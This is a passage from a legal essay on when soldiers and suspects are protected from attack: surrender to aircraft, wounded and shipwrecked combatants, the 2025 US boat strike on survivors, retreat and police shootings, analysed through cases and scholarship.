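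The official defence was that surrender in the middle of a hard fight is difficult to communicate and to receive, and that "the issue is one of reasonableness." Soldiers had to make their intention clear quickly. Someone who fought until the last possible moment risked that the attackers would not see his surrender, would not recognize it or could not stop in time. The report gave no figure for how long a soldier had between the arrival of the vehicles and the collapse of his part of the trench.

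Accounts differ on whether any of the soldiers buried by the ploughs were trying to surrender. Buchan writes that the ploughs entombed soldiers "who had sought to surrender". The Defense Department said that Iraqi forces made no offer of surrender in the breach, although the same report describes large numbers of Iraqis surrendering during it. The department may have meant that none of the men who were buried had offered to surrender, but that would be hard to know after they had been buried in the trench.

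The ICRC asks whether a method that makes surrender almost impossible amounts to refusing quarter. This is close to the Judge Advocate's point about the *Empire Dawn*. The prisoners are the best evidence for the Americans, but they show only that some people in those trenches could surrender. A soldier at the far end of the line, who could see the vehicles coming, had a better chance than one sheltering in a bunker when a blade reached it. The ICRC also asks whether there might have been more prisoners.

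If the tactic was lawful, it was because the Americans had little time. They did not know how strong the defenders were and feared chemical weapons, and halting in front of the trenches could have exposed the whole attack. An incident a few weeks earlier is harder to defend on that ground, because the American commander had hours to think about it.

On the night of 18 January 1991, American forces raided nine oil platforms off Kuwait from which Iraqi troops had reportedly been firing at allied aircraft. The Americans killed five Iraqis, wounded three and took 23 prisoners. A Navy board later examined what the commander had known beforehand, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Copters Told to Fire on Iraqis Who Appeared to Surrender* (1991) reported its findings. Six to eight hours before the raid, helicopter crews had seen two Iraqi soldiers, on separate platforms, waving pieces of light cloth.

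Commander Dennis Morral, captain of the frigate *Nicholas*, found the reports contradictory and decided that there was no "general surrender". He had some reason for caution, because Kuwaiti naval personnel had warned him that during the Iran–Iraq War, Iraqis on oil rigs had used false surrenders to draw Iranian troops into range. Another surveillance flight might have alerted the platforms to the raid. But he told his subordinates not to pass the sightings to his superiors, who could have delayed the raid or ordered further checks.

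The board found that Morral had shown "extremely poor judgment" but had broken neither the rules of engagement nor the laws of war. It recommended a letter of caution that would not go into his personnel file. The board gave some weight to the lack of evidence that the Iraqis would have surrendered as a group. Only one of the 23 prisoners had mentioned trying to surrender.

A soldier can surrender for himself alone, so the other troops' lack of interest in surrender doesn't settle the matter. It matters more whether it was feasible to find out more about the two men, or to treat their platforms differently. It counts against the two men that a piece of cloth is an ambiguous signal, and that hours later in the dark there may have been nothing to distinguish them from soldiers still manning the guns. It is unclear whether either man was killed.

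Robertson (1993), in *The Obligation to Accept Surrender*, discusses questions this raid left open, including what an officer must do if the signs are "ambiguous or mixed". Buchan describes a version of Robertson's article as a case study of whether the Iraqis on the platforms had effectively surrendered. On the principles above, the two men had to signal their surrender clearly, but once several crew members had reported the waving, Morral had to make whatever checks were feasible. He had at least six hours, so those checks surely included passing the reports up the chain of command.

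### "They can not surrender to aircraft"

On 22 February 2007, an American Apache helicopter with the call sign Crazyhorse 18 fired its 30 mm cannon at a truck near Baghdad. The two men in it were suspected of taking part in a mortar attack. In 2010 WikiLeaks published the military's log of what happened next, and Common Dreams (2010) reproduced the entry at some length. It contains this sequence:

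1. The men came out of the truck "wanting to surrender", in the crew's words.
2. They got back into the truck and drove north.
3. The crew received clearance to attack. A military lawyer had advised that the men "can not surrender to aircraft and are still valid targets".
4. The crew fired a Hellfire missile and missed, and the men ran into a shack.
5. With further approval, the crew destroyed the shack and killed both men.

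The second step is missing from some accounts, including the extracts in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *US Apache guns down surrendering insurgents* (2011) and those on Channel 4 News. It matters because driving away from a helicopter looks like an attempt to escape. Naval law has a comparable precedent in the *Pellworm* case of 1922. As the *Ruchteschell* report notes, Britain's Privy Council held that hauling down the flag is not enough to show surrender if the ship also changes course.

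But the lawyer gave a different reason, which would have applied equally to men who stayed beside the truck with their hands up. Buchan reports that the historian Adam Roberts called the advice "dogmatic and wrong". Roberts thinks troops on the ground can surrender to aircraft but have to do it clearly and unequivocally, and Buchan agrees.

The two men seem to have made their surrender clear at first, since the crew understood it and said so over the radio. It is less clear what they meant by driving off. The log gives no indication that anyone signalled to them to stay where they were. They had just come under cannon fire and could get no answer from the helicopter, so they might have driven away because they thought the crew had rejected their surrender or because they were terrified. Their run into the shack is even weaker evidence that they were trying to escape, because a missile had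 just been fired at them.

The crew also had some time. The log does not record the interval between the men's appearance and the missile, but the crew watched the area for about 20 minutes after destroying the shack, then left to refuel and rearm. They might have used some of those 20 minutes to keep the men in view, fire a warning burst ahead of the truck or call for troops.

Other American crews did much the same. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found another log entry, from six weeks earlier, in which a helicopter fired rockets at a truck, two men got out and surrendered, and ground troops detained them. Channel 4 News reported a third case, in which a helicopter team watched a surrendering insurgent until coalition forces arrived.

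### Custody or control

The lawyer's advice was an extreme version of a respectable position. Surrender traditionally ends with the winner taking the loser into custody, which an aircraft's crew usually can't do. According to Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte, some lawyers conclude that an offer to surrender to an aircraft never takes legal effect by itself, because nobody can reasonably expect the crew to accept it. On this view, a soldier who raises his hands to a drone has begun to surrender but only completes it when he reaches troops on the ground. Until then, the enemy could technically still attack him.

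The custody view, like Coleman's rule that a unit must be there to accept a surrender, removes the temptation for fighters to raise their hands whenever a helicopter appears and pick up their rifles after it runs low on fuel. Raising their hands would not be enough to save them.

Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte favour what they call the predominant approach, which decides each case on its circumstances. Under this approach, custody at the moment of surrender is unnecessary if the drone's operator has enough control over the person. They argue that the operator in Ukraine's procedure for Russian soldiers who want to surrender does much the same job as a single infantryman sent to escort prisoners. The operator can see raised hands, acknowledge them and lead the soldier to a collection point.

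Soldiers can surrender to a drone even if it is unarmed. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte point out that 20 soldiers could surrender to an enemy medic with no weapon, and they see no reason to treat an unarmed drone differently. An unarmed drone may be less able to stop the soldiers from escaping, but that doesn't affect whether they have surrendered.

On a third view, control is also irrelevant. Claude Bruderlein, a specialist in humanitarian policy at Harvard, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that protection "is not linked to the capacity to capture". If it were, forces without room for prisoners could lawfully kill everyone who surrendered to them.

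Past surrenders to aircraft count against the strict custody view. A US Navy chronology of the Gulf War records that hundreds of Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island waved white flags at a remotely piloted aircraft from the battleship *Missouri* in early March 1991, after a bombardment of their trenches, and describes this as a surrender. During the Vietnam War, according to Common Dreams, groups of North Vietnamese soldiers surrendered to American aircraft to avoid napalm, and the crews radioed their positions to ground troops. These cases show that soldiers can surrender to aircraft, but not that they can do so without ground troops to take them into custody.

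Surrender has two legal consequences, and much of the disagreement comes from treating them as one. The enemy must stop attacking, and the person becomes a prisoner of war, whom the captor must feed, shelter and treat. Requiring control makes sense for the second, because the drone's operator can hardly give anyone food or medical care from several kilometres away. Jasutis and colleagues, who divide surrender into attempted, processing and completed phases, say that combatants have "fallen into the power" of the enemy only after the enemy has concluded that the surrender is sincere and unconditional.

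Holding fire requires much less, and Article 41 treats capture and surrender as separate routes to protection. On that reading, Bruderlein is right about the duty not to attack, but the degree of control still affects how strong the evidence of surrender is. A crew that can watch a man, signal to him and see him obey has better reason to believe him than a pilot who glimpses him while flying at 800 kilometres an hour.

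Lawyers also disagree more broadly about whether force against enemy fighters has limits even before they surrender. In *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants*, Goodman (2013) rejects the view that lethal force is always allowed against a combatant until he offers to surrender, and concludes that states agreed to important restraints. If he is right, an aircraft crew with complete power over a helpless enemy may have less freedom to fire than the custody view assumes.

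### What the attacker must know

A soldier who carelessly shoots someone who is surrendering may break Article 41 without committing a war crime. Article 85 of the same treaty makes the attack a "grave breach", one of the violations that states must prosecute, only if the attacker acts wilfully and "in the knowledge" that the victim is *hors de combat*. Similarly, the International Criminal Court's Elements of Crimes, which set out what prosecutors have to prove, require that the attacker was aware of the facts that put the victim out of combat.

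| What was in the attacker's mind | Breach of Article 41? | War crime? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saw the surrender and understood it | Yes | Yes |
| Saw and understood it, but thought the law gave no protection | Yes | Usually |
| Suspected a surrender and avoided finding out | Yes, if a reasonable check would have revealed it | Disputed |
| Never noticed, though a reasonable combatant would have | Yes | No |
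| Never noticed, and nobody reasonable would have | No | No |

The prosecution has to prove that the attacker was aware of the facts, and ordinary mistakes about how the law applies to those facts are no excuse. An attacker who sees a man drop his rifle and raise his hands has the required awareness, even if he has never heard the phrase *hors de combat*. The crew's words in the 2007 log are so damaging because they are evidence of that awareness. Bruderlein thought that if the log was accurate, the crew and the officer who cleared the attack would be guilty but the lawyer would not, since responsibility lies with those who use force and their chain of command. Mark Ellis of the International Bar Association was more cautious on Channel 4 News. He saw enough evidence to justify an investigation, and stressed that a pilot who thinks somebody is surrendering may not fire.

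A defence lawyer would start by pointing out that the truck was driving north. If the crew believed that the men had abandoned their surrender and were escaping, the crew did not know that the men were still protected, and even a careless mistake of fact like that can defeat a charge. But the clearance, as logged, is based on the claim about aircraft, and escape does not appear in it.

Von Ruchteschell's case is the main authority for convicting someone who avoids finding out. The Judge Advocate would have accepted recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, which it has read as excluding recklessness. Morral's decision to keep the sightings from his superiors falls somewhere between recklessness and knowledge. He knew that his crews had seen men waving cloth, but not that the men had surrendered,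 and his order made it less likely that anyone would find out.

Under the court's statute, a military commander can be criminally responsible without knowing that subordinates were committing crimes, if the commander should have known and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. But the subordinates must first have committed a crime, and whether an attack on someone who has surrendered is a crime normally depends on what the person who fired knew.

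It is difficult to prove that an attacker should have noticed a surrender when the attacker writes the record. In a video of an Apache attack from July 2004, a man gets out of his vehicle with his hands up or behind his head, and the crew fires on him. The military's log of the incident lists weapons found at the site and one dead enemy, but contains nothing about the man's hands.

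## Injury, unconsciousness and shipwreck

A soldier who surrenders has to show it, but the law protects a soldier knocked unconscious by a blast even if he gives no signal and would have fought to the death if awake. The other side has to work out his condition from how he looks and moves.

### Three wounded men

Article 41's incapacity rule protects a wounded person only if the wound leaves him unable to defend himself. A soldier with a broken finger is wounded but can still fight. A healthy soldier who has run out of ammunition may be defenceless, but not because of a wound or sickness, so on the usual reading he must surrender to be protected.

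A man with a shattered leg may still be holding a rifle. According to the official commentary on the Protocol, which Umbrello and Wood quote, a defenceless adversary is *hors de combat* "whether or not he has laid down arms", so the rifle matters only if he can use it. The enemy may shoot him if he is propped against a wall with two working hands, but not if his arms are also broken and the rifle is lying across his chest. Many real cases must fall between these two, because blood loss and shock weaken people gradually, whereas Article 41 sets a single threshold. From 100 metres away, the best evidence is probably whether the muzzle follows anyone who moves.

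Suppose a badly wounded man has lost his rifle and is crawling towards a radio. The radio may be a means of defence, since someone who can call in artillery is not helpless even if he can't stand. Using it may also be a hostile act, because the official commentary counts trying to communicate with one's own side as one. The legal scholar Yoram Dinstein, quoted in Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers*, has a narrower test: whether the person is "still participating in the battle action". By that test, a call for artillery would end the man's protection, but a call for a stretcher presumably would not.

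A wounded soldier moving toward a radio may only be trying to reach cover. An enemy standing next to him can kick the radio out of reach, but one watching from a distance has to guess what the call would be about, and the law offers little guidance on that.

A man who is lying still may be unconscious, dead, keeping his head down or pretending to be hurt. If he is unconscious, he is protected but can do nothing to prove it. If he is only sheltering from gunfire, he is a lawful target and has deceived nobody. If he is pretending, he isn't protected either, and he commits perfidy if he uses the pretence to kill someone. When someone may be surrendering, the enemy can shout an order and see whether he obeys, but a motionless man's silence doesn't show which of these states he is in.

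Article 41 has no rule for cases of doubt, so much depends in practice on what else the attackers could do. Soldiers 200 metres away from a man who may be unconscious can usually leave him where he is and watch him, but those who have to step over him to reach the next room take a real risk if they wrongly assume he is unconscious.

### Shipwreck

Article 41 doesn't mention shipwreck, but the customary rule and other treaties do. The Second Geneva Convention of 1949, which binds the United States, covers shipwreck "from any cause", including an aircraft's forced landing at sea. In conflicts between a state and an armed group, the main treaty rule is Article 3, which appears in all four Geneva Conventions and protects people who are out of combat. The US *Law of War Manual* describes people incapacitated by wounds, sickness or shipwreck as helpless and says "it would be dishonorable and inhumane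 to make them the object of attack."

A shipwrecked person need not be injured. Just Security cites the commentary in the *San Remo Manual*, an influential guide to the law of naval warfare, under which survivors in a lifeboat are protected even if they are fit and might fight again later. They lose protection only if they resume hostile acts. Having a weapon or a radio is not enough, since military pilots fly with both. Under the US Navy's handbook, troops on their way ashore to attack do not count as shipwrecked unless they are clearly in distress.

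The commentary on the Second Geneva Convention is stricter about small boats. Attackers have few people to watch, so they can notice when a wounded or shipwrecked person stops fighting, and the commentary concludes that they are obliged to. It warns that a combatant's status "may change within seconds".

### The boat strike of 2 September 2025

On 2 September 2025 the US military began attacking boats that it accused of carrying drugs. The first target was a speedboat from Venezuela with 11 people aboard. According to *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (Turse, 2026), the attacking aircraft looked civilian, with its munitions hidden inside the fuselage. It flew low enough to be noticed, and the boat turned back towards Venezuela before the attack.

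The first strike killed nine people and capsized the boat. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* gives the fullest account of what followed, based on unnamed officials and people who saw the video or attended briefings. Two men climbed onto the overturned hull and waved their arms while an American aircraft filmed them. They drifted for about 45 minutes (41, according to Just Security). During that time Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of Joint Special Operations Command, asked his senior legal adviser about attacking again. According to a lawmaker, Bradley later told Congress that the adviser had considered a second strike lawful and that, after some debate, nobody in the room had objected. The legal advice itself is not public. Bradley then ordered the strike, which killed both men, and two more missiles sank the wreck.

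A US official familiar with Bradley's thinking told The Intercept that Bradley had not seen the waving as a "two-arm surrender". Bradley declined to comment. Four former military lawyers rejected this as a defence, and two called it "ridiculous". Eugene Fidell, a former Coast Guard lawyer now at Yale, said that people wave to attract attention and that the military should have rescued the men. The lawmaker, who had watched the video, thought at least one of the men had waved with both arms.

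Shipwrecked people are protected without having to make any gesture, so it should not have mattered whether either man used both arms. The two men were sitting on a capsized hull with no engine, and members of Congress who saw the video described them as shirtless and unarmed, with no means of communication. Once that was clear, they could lose protection only by committing a hostile act or trying to escape. Waving is not a hostile act or an escape attempt, and, as Just Security argues, neither is trying to right a wrecked boat. The men also had no practical way of escaping.

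Surrender was an especially poor test in this case because the men may not have known that anyone had attacked them, and people can hardly signal surrender to an enemy they don't know about. The men had seen a plane that looked civilian, and then their boat exploded. Just Security suggests that they might have blamed the engine or a floating munition.

Five people familiar with Bradley's briefings took the men's waving as a signal for help, rescue or surrender. An observer did not need to decide which, because any of the three meant that the men should not be attacked.

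Bradley may have considered more than surrender. The remark about two arms is second-hand, and he and the government have given other reasons for the second strike.

The most serious argument for the strike is that its target was the boat. Bradley reportedly said that the wreck was still afloat and still held cocaine. A classified Justice Department opinion treats such cargo as a lawful military target because selling it brings in money for the cartels. This argument fits the law better than the one about surrender, because Article 41 forbids making a protected person "the object of attack" but does not forbid every attack that might also harm one. But the US manual requires feasible precautions to reduce the risk to people who are out of combat, and the Americans had about 45 minutes in which they could have dropped a raft, called the Coast Guard or waited. Just Security also denies that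 the drugs were a military target at all. Accounts of the strike's purpose also conflict. Pentagon officials told lawmakers that it was meant to sink the boat, but according to sources cited by KEYT, the military knew about the survivors and meant to kill them as well.

Associated Press' *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate U.S. military's boat strikes in Latin America* reports that the White House called the second strike "self-defense". It is hard to see what threat an overturned hull posed. Bradley also reportedly said that the men could have floated to safety and gone back to trafficking. The same could be said of almost any shipwrecked sailor, including an American one, and the *San Remo Manual*'s commentary rules out this argument.

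The military treated later survivors differently. After a strike on 16 October 2025, US forces rescued two men and sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador. After another on 27 October, they alerted the Mexican navy to a man clinging to wreckage, but searchers never found him. These responses show that rescue was sometimes feasible. One official told The Intercept that the change proved the military knew the September killings were wrong, but it could equally reflect caution adopted afterwards.

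### The *Peleus* trial

In March 1944 the German submarine U-852 sank the Greek steamer *Peleus* in the Atlantic. The submarine's commander, Heinz Eck, then had his men fire machine guns and throw grenades at the rafts and wreckage that survivors were clinging to. A British military court in Hamburg tried him in October 1945.

Eck argued that he had to destroy the wreckage because Allied aircraft that spotted it would hunt for his submarine. He also said the rafts might have carried signalling equipment. The Judge Advocate observed that Eck had stayed in the area for about five hours, when the obvious way to protect the submarine was to leave quickly. The court convicted Eck and sentenced him to death. Just Security cites the case as rejecting the claim that survivors may be attacked because they might be able to signal.

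Like the Pentagon, Eck claimed that his target was the wreckage and not the people on it. His excuse was better, because enemy aircraft were a real danger to submarines, whereas there is no evidence that the two men or their boat endangered American forces. His guilt did not depend on whether the survivors had surrendered. One important difference between the cases is that nobody doubted Britain and Germany were at war, while most of the legal argument about the boat strikes is over whether there was a war.

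### Did the law of war apply?

The Trump administration says the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels that it has designated as terrorist groups. Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, disagrees in *Submission by the Special Rapporteur* (Saul, 2026). He explains that an armed conflict with a non-state group requires fairly intense fighting and a group organized well enough to wage it, and he finds neither. He argues that smuggling drugs is not military violence and that one side cannot create an armed conflict by shooting at people who are not fighting back.

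Saul concludes that the law of war, including its ban on attacking survivors who are *hors de combat*, is the wrong framework. This doesn't help the government, because human rights law allows officials to use lethal force only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life. At sea, they must first signal a vessel to stop and then fire across its bows. On this view, the men on the hull were already protected before they were shipwrecked, and the first strike was as unlawful as the second.

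Just Security agrees that there was no armed conflict, but argues that the second strike was illegal either way. In peacetime, sailors have a duty to rescue people in distress. In 1988 the US Navy court-martialled the captain of the USS *Dubuque* for giving too little help to 80 Vietnamese refugees adrift in a junk. If there was an armed conflict, the men were shipwrecked, and the rule that protects shipwrecked people applied. The government's theory that there was a conflict may therefore help to justify the attack on the moving boat, but it weakens the case for the attack on the hull.

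No court appears to have ruled on the deaths of the two men. In May 2026, the Pentagon inspector general's office announced that it would check whether the strikes had followed the military's usual six-phase targeting procedure, but not whether they were legal. Victims' families have sued over a different strike, on 14 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Family of Military Boat Strike Victims Sue Over Deaths*). The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights held a hearing on the campaign in March 2026. In August, two officials told Turse (2026) that the Pentagon's annual casualty report counted no civilian deaths from the 2025 boat strikes (*Total Whitewash*).

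In September 2026, Saul went further and found "reasonable grounds to believe" that 68 attacks, which killed 223 people, were crimes against humanity (Zhang, 2026, *UN Report Finds US Boat Strikes Violate International Law*). The headline *UN report says drug boat strikes are war crimes* (Campbell, 2026) uses the wrong label, because war crimes require an armed conflict and Saul denies that there is one. His finding does not bind any court. The strikes have continued, and one on 30 November killed six people (Ceder, 2026, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*).

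### Powerless against a particular weapon

The men on the hull could not have harmed anyone, and the wreckage and open water made that clear. Umbrello and Wood argue that a healthy, armed soldier on dry land can be just as powerless if his enemy's weapons are good enough. Their main example is Iraqi infantry whose rifles are useless against tanks.

Umbrello and Wood start from the commentary's remark that a defenceless adversary is *hors de combat*. They replace "defenceless" with "powerless", because armies lawfully shell and bomb people who have no defence against shells and bombs. A defenceless soldier can't protect himself but may still be able to hurt somebody, whereas a powerless one can't hurt the attacker or anyone on the attacker's side, and so has dropped out of the fighting. They conclude that a powerless soldier is already "in the power of an adverse Party", the wording of Article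 41's first route, although nobody has captured him.

On this view, a soldier may be a lawful target for one weapon and not for another. Umbrello and Wood imagine an autonomous Reaper drone that is on its way to kill an insurgent leader when it passes over a company of heavily armed fighters isolated in the hills. The fighters cannot hit the drone, so they are arguably *hors de combat* and the drone should fly on. If the drone is instead escorting Navy SEALs travelling by road, the fighters can kill the SEALs, and the drone may attack. No single standard would therefore suit every autonomous weapon, and commanders would need to be able to change a weapon's standard as the situation changed.

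Umbrello and Wood add that the tank crews must be fairly sure the Iraqis are powerless, and that the Iraqis must put down their rifles if told to. They also accept that reasonable people may disagree about the example, and say the Iraqis need not "necessarily" count as out of combat.

An enemy may lawfully bomb the supply train far from the front, which is still a problem for Umbrello and Wood. They offer a variant in which the train is stuck behind a deep river and every strong bridge is down. The tank crews aboard can't reach the war, so Umbrello and Wood would protect them, though the enemy might still destroy the tanks if it could spare the crews. The variant is more persuasive than the original example but doesn't support it, because the Iraqi infantry are not stranded. They can walk away from the tanks and shoot at Coalition foot soldiers the next morning, so they are more like crews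 on a train that is still moving. Whether they are powerless depends on how far ahead one looks, and Umbrello and Wood don't say how far to look.

There is a reasonable explanation for why the law treats sleeping and unconscious soldiers differently, although the difference has been cited as a sign that the law is already inconsistent. An attacker who has put a soldier out of action has already achieved what the law allows him to aim for, whereas a sleeping soldier is still part of a working army and will return to duty when he wakes. The law's wording supports this explanation, since "has been rendered unconscious" would be an odd way to describe someone who fell asleep. The explanation isn't perfect, because a soldier with a mild concussion may recover sooner than a sleeping one wakes.

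The biggest difficulty for this argument may be that states routinely use aircraft to attack people who can't hit back. Umbrello and Wood reply that aircraft supporting ground troops are protecting soldiers whom those people could kill. For drone strikes on insurgents with no friendly troops nearby, they suggest that the target may still count as in combat if he could harm others, including third parties. But almost any armed fighter could eventually harm somebody, so the argument protects very few people if future harm to third parties counts. Otherwise it rules out a large part of modern air warfare, a conclusion that states have shown no sign of accepting.

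Article 41's structure also counts against reading "in the power of" to cover everyone who can do no harm, because the separate route to protection for the unconscious and badly wounded would then add very little. On the narrower reading, in which the phrase means something close to physical control, each route protects some people the others do not.

### Goodman on defenceless fighters

Goodman reaches a similar result by asking what the attacker could do instead of killing. He defends a maxim associated with Jean Pictet, a former vice president of the ICRC, that if soldiers can put an enemy out of action by capturing him, they should not injure him, and if they can do it by injuring him, they should not kill him. Goodman finds support for this in Article 35 of Additional Protocol I, which in his reading prohibits killing enemy combatants when it is manifestly unnecessary, and in Article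 41, which protects those who are completely defenceless and at the enemy's mercy.

He illustrates the maxim with invented cases. In one, a special forces unit finds an enemy commander in the shower with his back turned and shoots him, although it could easily have seized him. In another, a fighter who has lost his last weapon crouches, surrounded by soldiers aiming rifles at him. He shouts that he will not surrender, and they open fire. In a third, an enemy with a handgun is hiding at the bottom of a well without food or a rope. The platoon above has plenty of time to wait but drops grenades on him.

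The man in the ring of rifles is the clearest case against treating surrender as the only way out of combat. He has expressly refused to surrender, but he can't fight and the soldiers can take hold of him. The man in the well is a harder case because he is armed and unhurt. He could shoot anyone who leaned over the edge, so he is not quite defenceless, but the platoon can avoid that danger by standing back.

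The objections to Umbrello and Wood have less force against Goodman's approach. A bomber can't capture a trainload of troops far behind enemy lines, so the maxim does not stop it from attacking. It also wouldn't protect soldiers asleep in barracks from an air raid, but it might well protect one of them from a commando standing over his bed, because the commando could tie him up without danger.

Many military lawyers reject even this. When the ICRC published guidance in 2009 that drew on Pictet's maxim, the American lawyer Hays Parks called the theory "flawed beyond repair", and critics argued that states had never accepted it. Goodman replies that the critics have overlooked much of the historical record. He limits his claim to cases where killing is manifestly unnecessary and capture would not endanger the attackers, and he says breaking the rule would not always be a crime.

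A drone armed only with missiles can't capture anyone, so on its own it would seldom have a gentler option. But Goodman's maxim applies to the whole force, not just the weapon. On his account, Yemen's government may not have the CIA bomb a known militant's house merely to avoid the political difficulty of detaining him, if local forces could easily arrest him. This holds even if the drone's crew had no other way of stopping him.

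## Retreat, abandoned attacks and withdrawn consent

A soldier who stops fighting by retreating, without surrendering or being wounded, gains no protection under the law of war. Buchan finds nothing in the treaties, their commentaries or military manuals that treats retreat as a sign of surrender, and the US *Law of War Manual* states that "Retreat is not the same as surrender." The manual's reason is that retreating troops may counterattack, form a new defensive line or otherwise help the war effort. Leaving does much more to change what others may do to a person in other settings, including fistfights, car chases and sex.

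### The columns leaving Kuwait, 1991

At the end of the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft attacked Iraqi columns leaving Kuwait City on the road journalists named the Highway of Death. The Defense Department defended both this attack and the burial of the trenches in a report to Congress, which the ICRC reprints.

By the department's account, US Central Command learned in the early hours of 27 February that vehicles were gathering in the city. The American commander feared that these forces would join Republican Guard units to the west. He let them drive out before attacking, because an attack in the city could damage a lot of civilian property and might persuade the Iraqis to stay and fight there. Mines laid across the highway then blocked the column in front and behind, and air attacks began at about 2 a.m. The attacks destroyed more than 200 tanks and hundreds of other vehicles, many of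 them full of goods looted from Kuwaitis.

The department argued that the law permits attacks on enemy combatants "whether advancing, retreating, or standing still". Nobody in the column had offered to surrender, and the Americans had no duty to invite surrender. The Americans also did not know how well organized the column was or what it intended to do. To show that a retreating force can be dangerous, the department cited the US Marines' march out of the Chosin Reservoir in Korea in 1950, during which they defeated two Chinese armies despite being outnumbered four to one.

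The Chosin example shows that some retreating forces are dangerous, not that this one was. But the rule doesn't require proof of danger in each case, because a soldier's membership in the enemy's forces makes him a lawful target. Buchan also cites the ICRC as endorsing the rule, but the sentence he quotes is almost word for word from the Defense Department's report, so it may not be independent support.

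Critics such as Chediac (1992), in *The Massacre of Withdrawing Soldiers on "The Highway of Death"*, stressed that the Iraqis were withdrawing in compliance with UN resolutions when American planes blocked the road and bombed them. She also described the bodies of "tens of thousands" of soldiers, a figure that is probably far too high. The Project on Defense Alternatives' *The Wages of War* estimates that the incidents killed between 800 and 1,000 people. This estimate fits better with the Defense Department's statement that most of the soldiers fled into the desert as soon as the column stopped, and with the report in Time's *Death Highway, Revisited* that correspondents found many abandoned vehicles.

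The point about the UN resolutions has moral force, because it seems unfair to demand that an army leave and then bomb it on the way out. It is legally weak, however, because the resolutions required Iraq to withdraw but did not declare a ceasefire or protect its retreating soldiers.

The ICRC's harder question is whether the Iraqis were *hors de combat* once the mines had trapped them. On the usual reading they were not, because they had not been wounded or captured and were not surrendering. Umbrello and Wood might well consider them protected, because men stuck on a road under air attack could do little harm to anyone, though this again depends on how far ahead one looks.

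The Coalition had offered these soldiers more than the law required. It had warned in leaflets throughout the ground campaign that it would attack vehicles but not soldiers who abandoned them. An Iraqi who could not surrender to a plane could therefore save himself by getting out and walking away. According to Time, pilots "often" did not fire at people fleeing on foot, which suggests that they mostly kept the promise but may sometimes have broken it.

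### An aggressor who backs off

The criminal law of self-defence gives withdrawal a much larger role. Someone who starts a fight normally has no right to use force when the victim hits back, because the victim is acting lawfully. Section 35.15 of New York's Penal Law restores that right if the aggressor withdraws and effectively communicates the withdrawal to the other person, who still continues the fight by using or threatening unlawful force.

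Suppose a man punches a stranger outside a bar, then steps back with his palms open and says he's finished. If the stranger then comes after him with a bottle, the stranger is the attacker, because he was allowed to hit back only while the threat lasted. Merely stepping back would not protect an enemy soldier, because a soldier's permission to shoot doesn't depend on a threat from the particular person he is aiming at.

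The man outside the bar has to say something because stepping back is ambiguous. He could be giving up or making room to draw a knife. In *People v. Button* (1895), a leading case, the Supreme Court of California held that an aggressor's secret intention to withdraw does not restore his right to self-defence, since it gives the victim no reason to think that the danger is over. If it did, the aggressor could lawfully injure a victim who reasonably believed that he was still under attack, and both would be acting in self-defence. The requirement to communicate avoids this by making the person who started the fight bear the risk of a misunderstanding.

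The *Button* court applied this even when the victim could not take in the message. If the aggressor's own blows have left the victim too dazed to understand that the fight is over, the aggressor must accept the consequences. The Judge Advocate in von Ruchteschell's trial reasoned similarly, saying that a commander could not escape guilt by making it impossible for a ship to signal. In both cases, the person who made communication impossible cannot benefit from the lack of communication.

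Other rules are slightly less strict. Under section 13-404 of Arizona's criminal code, the aggressor need only withdraw, or clearly communicate the intention to withdraw if he reasonably believes he can't do so safely. California's standard jury instructions make an exception for someone who starts a fight with minor force and meets a sudden deadly response. That person may defend himself at once, because he has no time to announce anything.

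An aggressor who withdraws from a fight has to make that clear at the time, but he doesn't have to prove in court that he did. In the Arizona Court of Appeals' *In re Christian D* (2012), a youth claimed that he had used a knife because, after he "had disengaged himself from the confrontation", a bigger opponent kept coming at him. The court explained that once the accused produces evidence of self-defence, the state must disprove it beyond a reasonable doubt. An aggressor who made his withdrawal clear therefore doesn't lose merely because the witnesses disagree about it.

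### When police must stop shooting

The law protects a fleeing criminal suspect much more than a fleeing soldier. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that police may not shoot a fleeing suspect just to prevent an escape. They need probable cause to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to someone.

*Plumhoff v. Rickard* (2014) concerned a driver who did pose such a threat. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's account in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the driver sped away from a traffic stop and tried to outrun as many as six police cars for more than five minutes, sometimes at over 100 miles per hour. He then hit a police car and nearly stopped, but kept pressing the accelerator until his wheels spun, and put the car into reverse. Officers fired 15 shots in about 10 seconds, and the driver and his passenger died.

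The driver's daughter argued that the chase was already over when the officers fired, and that 15 shots were too many in any case. The Court rejected both arguments. It found that a reasonable officer would have concluded that the driver meant to resume his escape and would endanger others again if he succeeded. It also held that if officers are justified in firing to end a severe threat to public safety, they need not stop until the threat has ended. The Court added that the case would have been different if the officers had begun a second round of shots after the first had clearly incapacitated the driver, or if he had clearly given himself up.

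Those two exceptions are close to the incapacity and surrender provisions in Article 41. Both exceptions use the word "clearly", so in practice a suspect under fire has to make the change obvious. The Court did not say how often an officer has to check for such a change. Ten seconds is long enough for a driver to raise his hands or lose consciousness, and an officer who decides at the first shot to keep firing may not notice either.

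*Barnes* settled how much of an encounter a court considers when it judges a shooting. In 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Felix told him to get out, Barnes opened the door but restarted the engine, and the car began to move. Felix jumped onto the doorsill and shouted at Barnes not to move. Two seconds after jumping, he fired the first of two shots into the car, without being able to see inside. Barnes stopped the car before he died.

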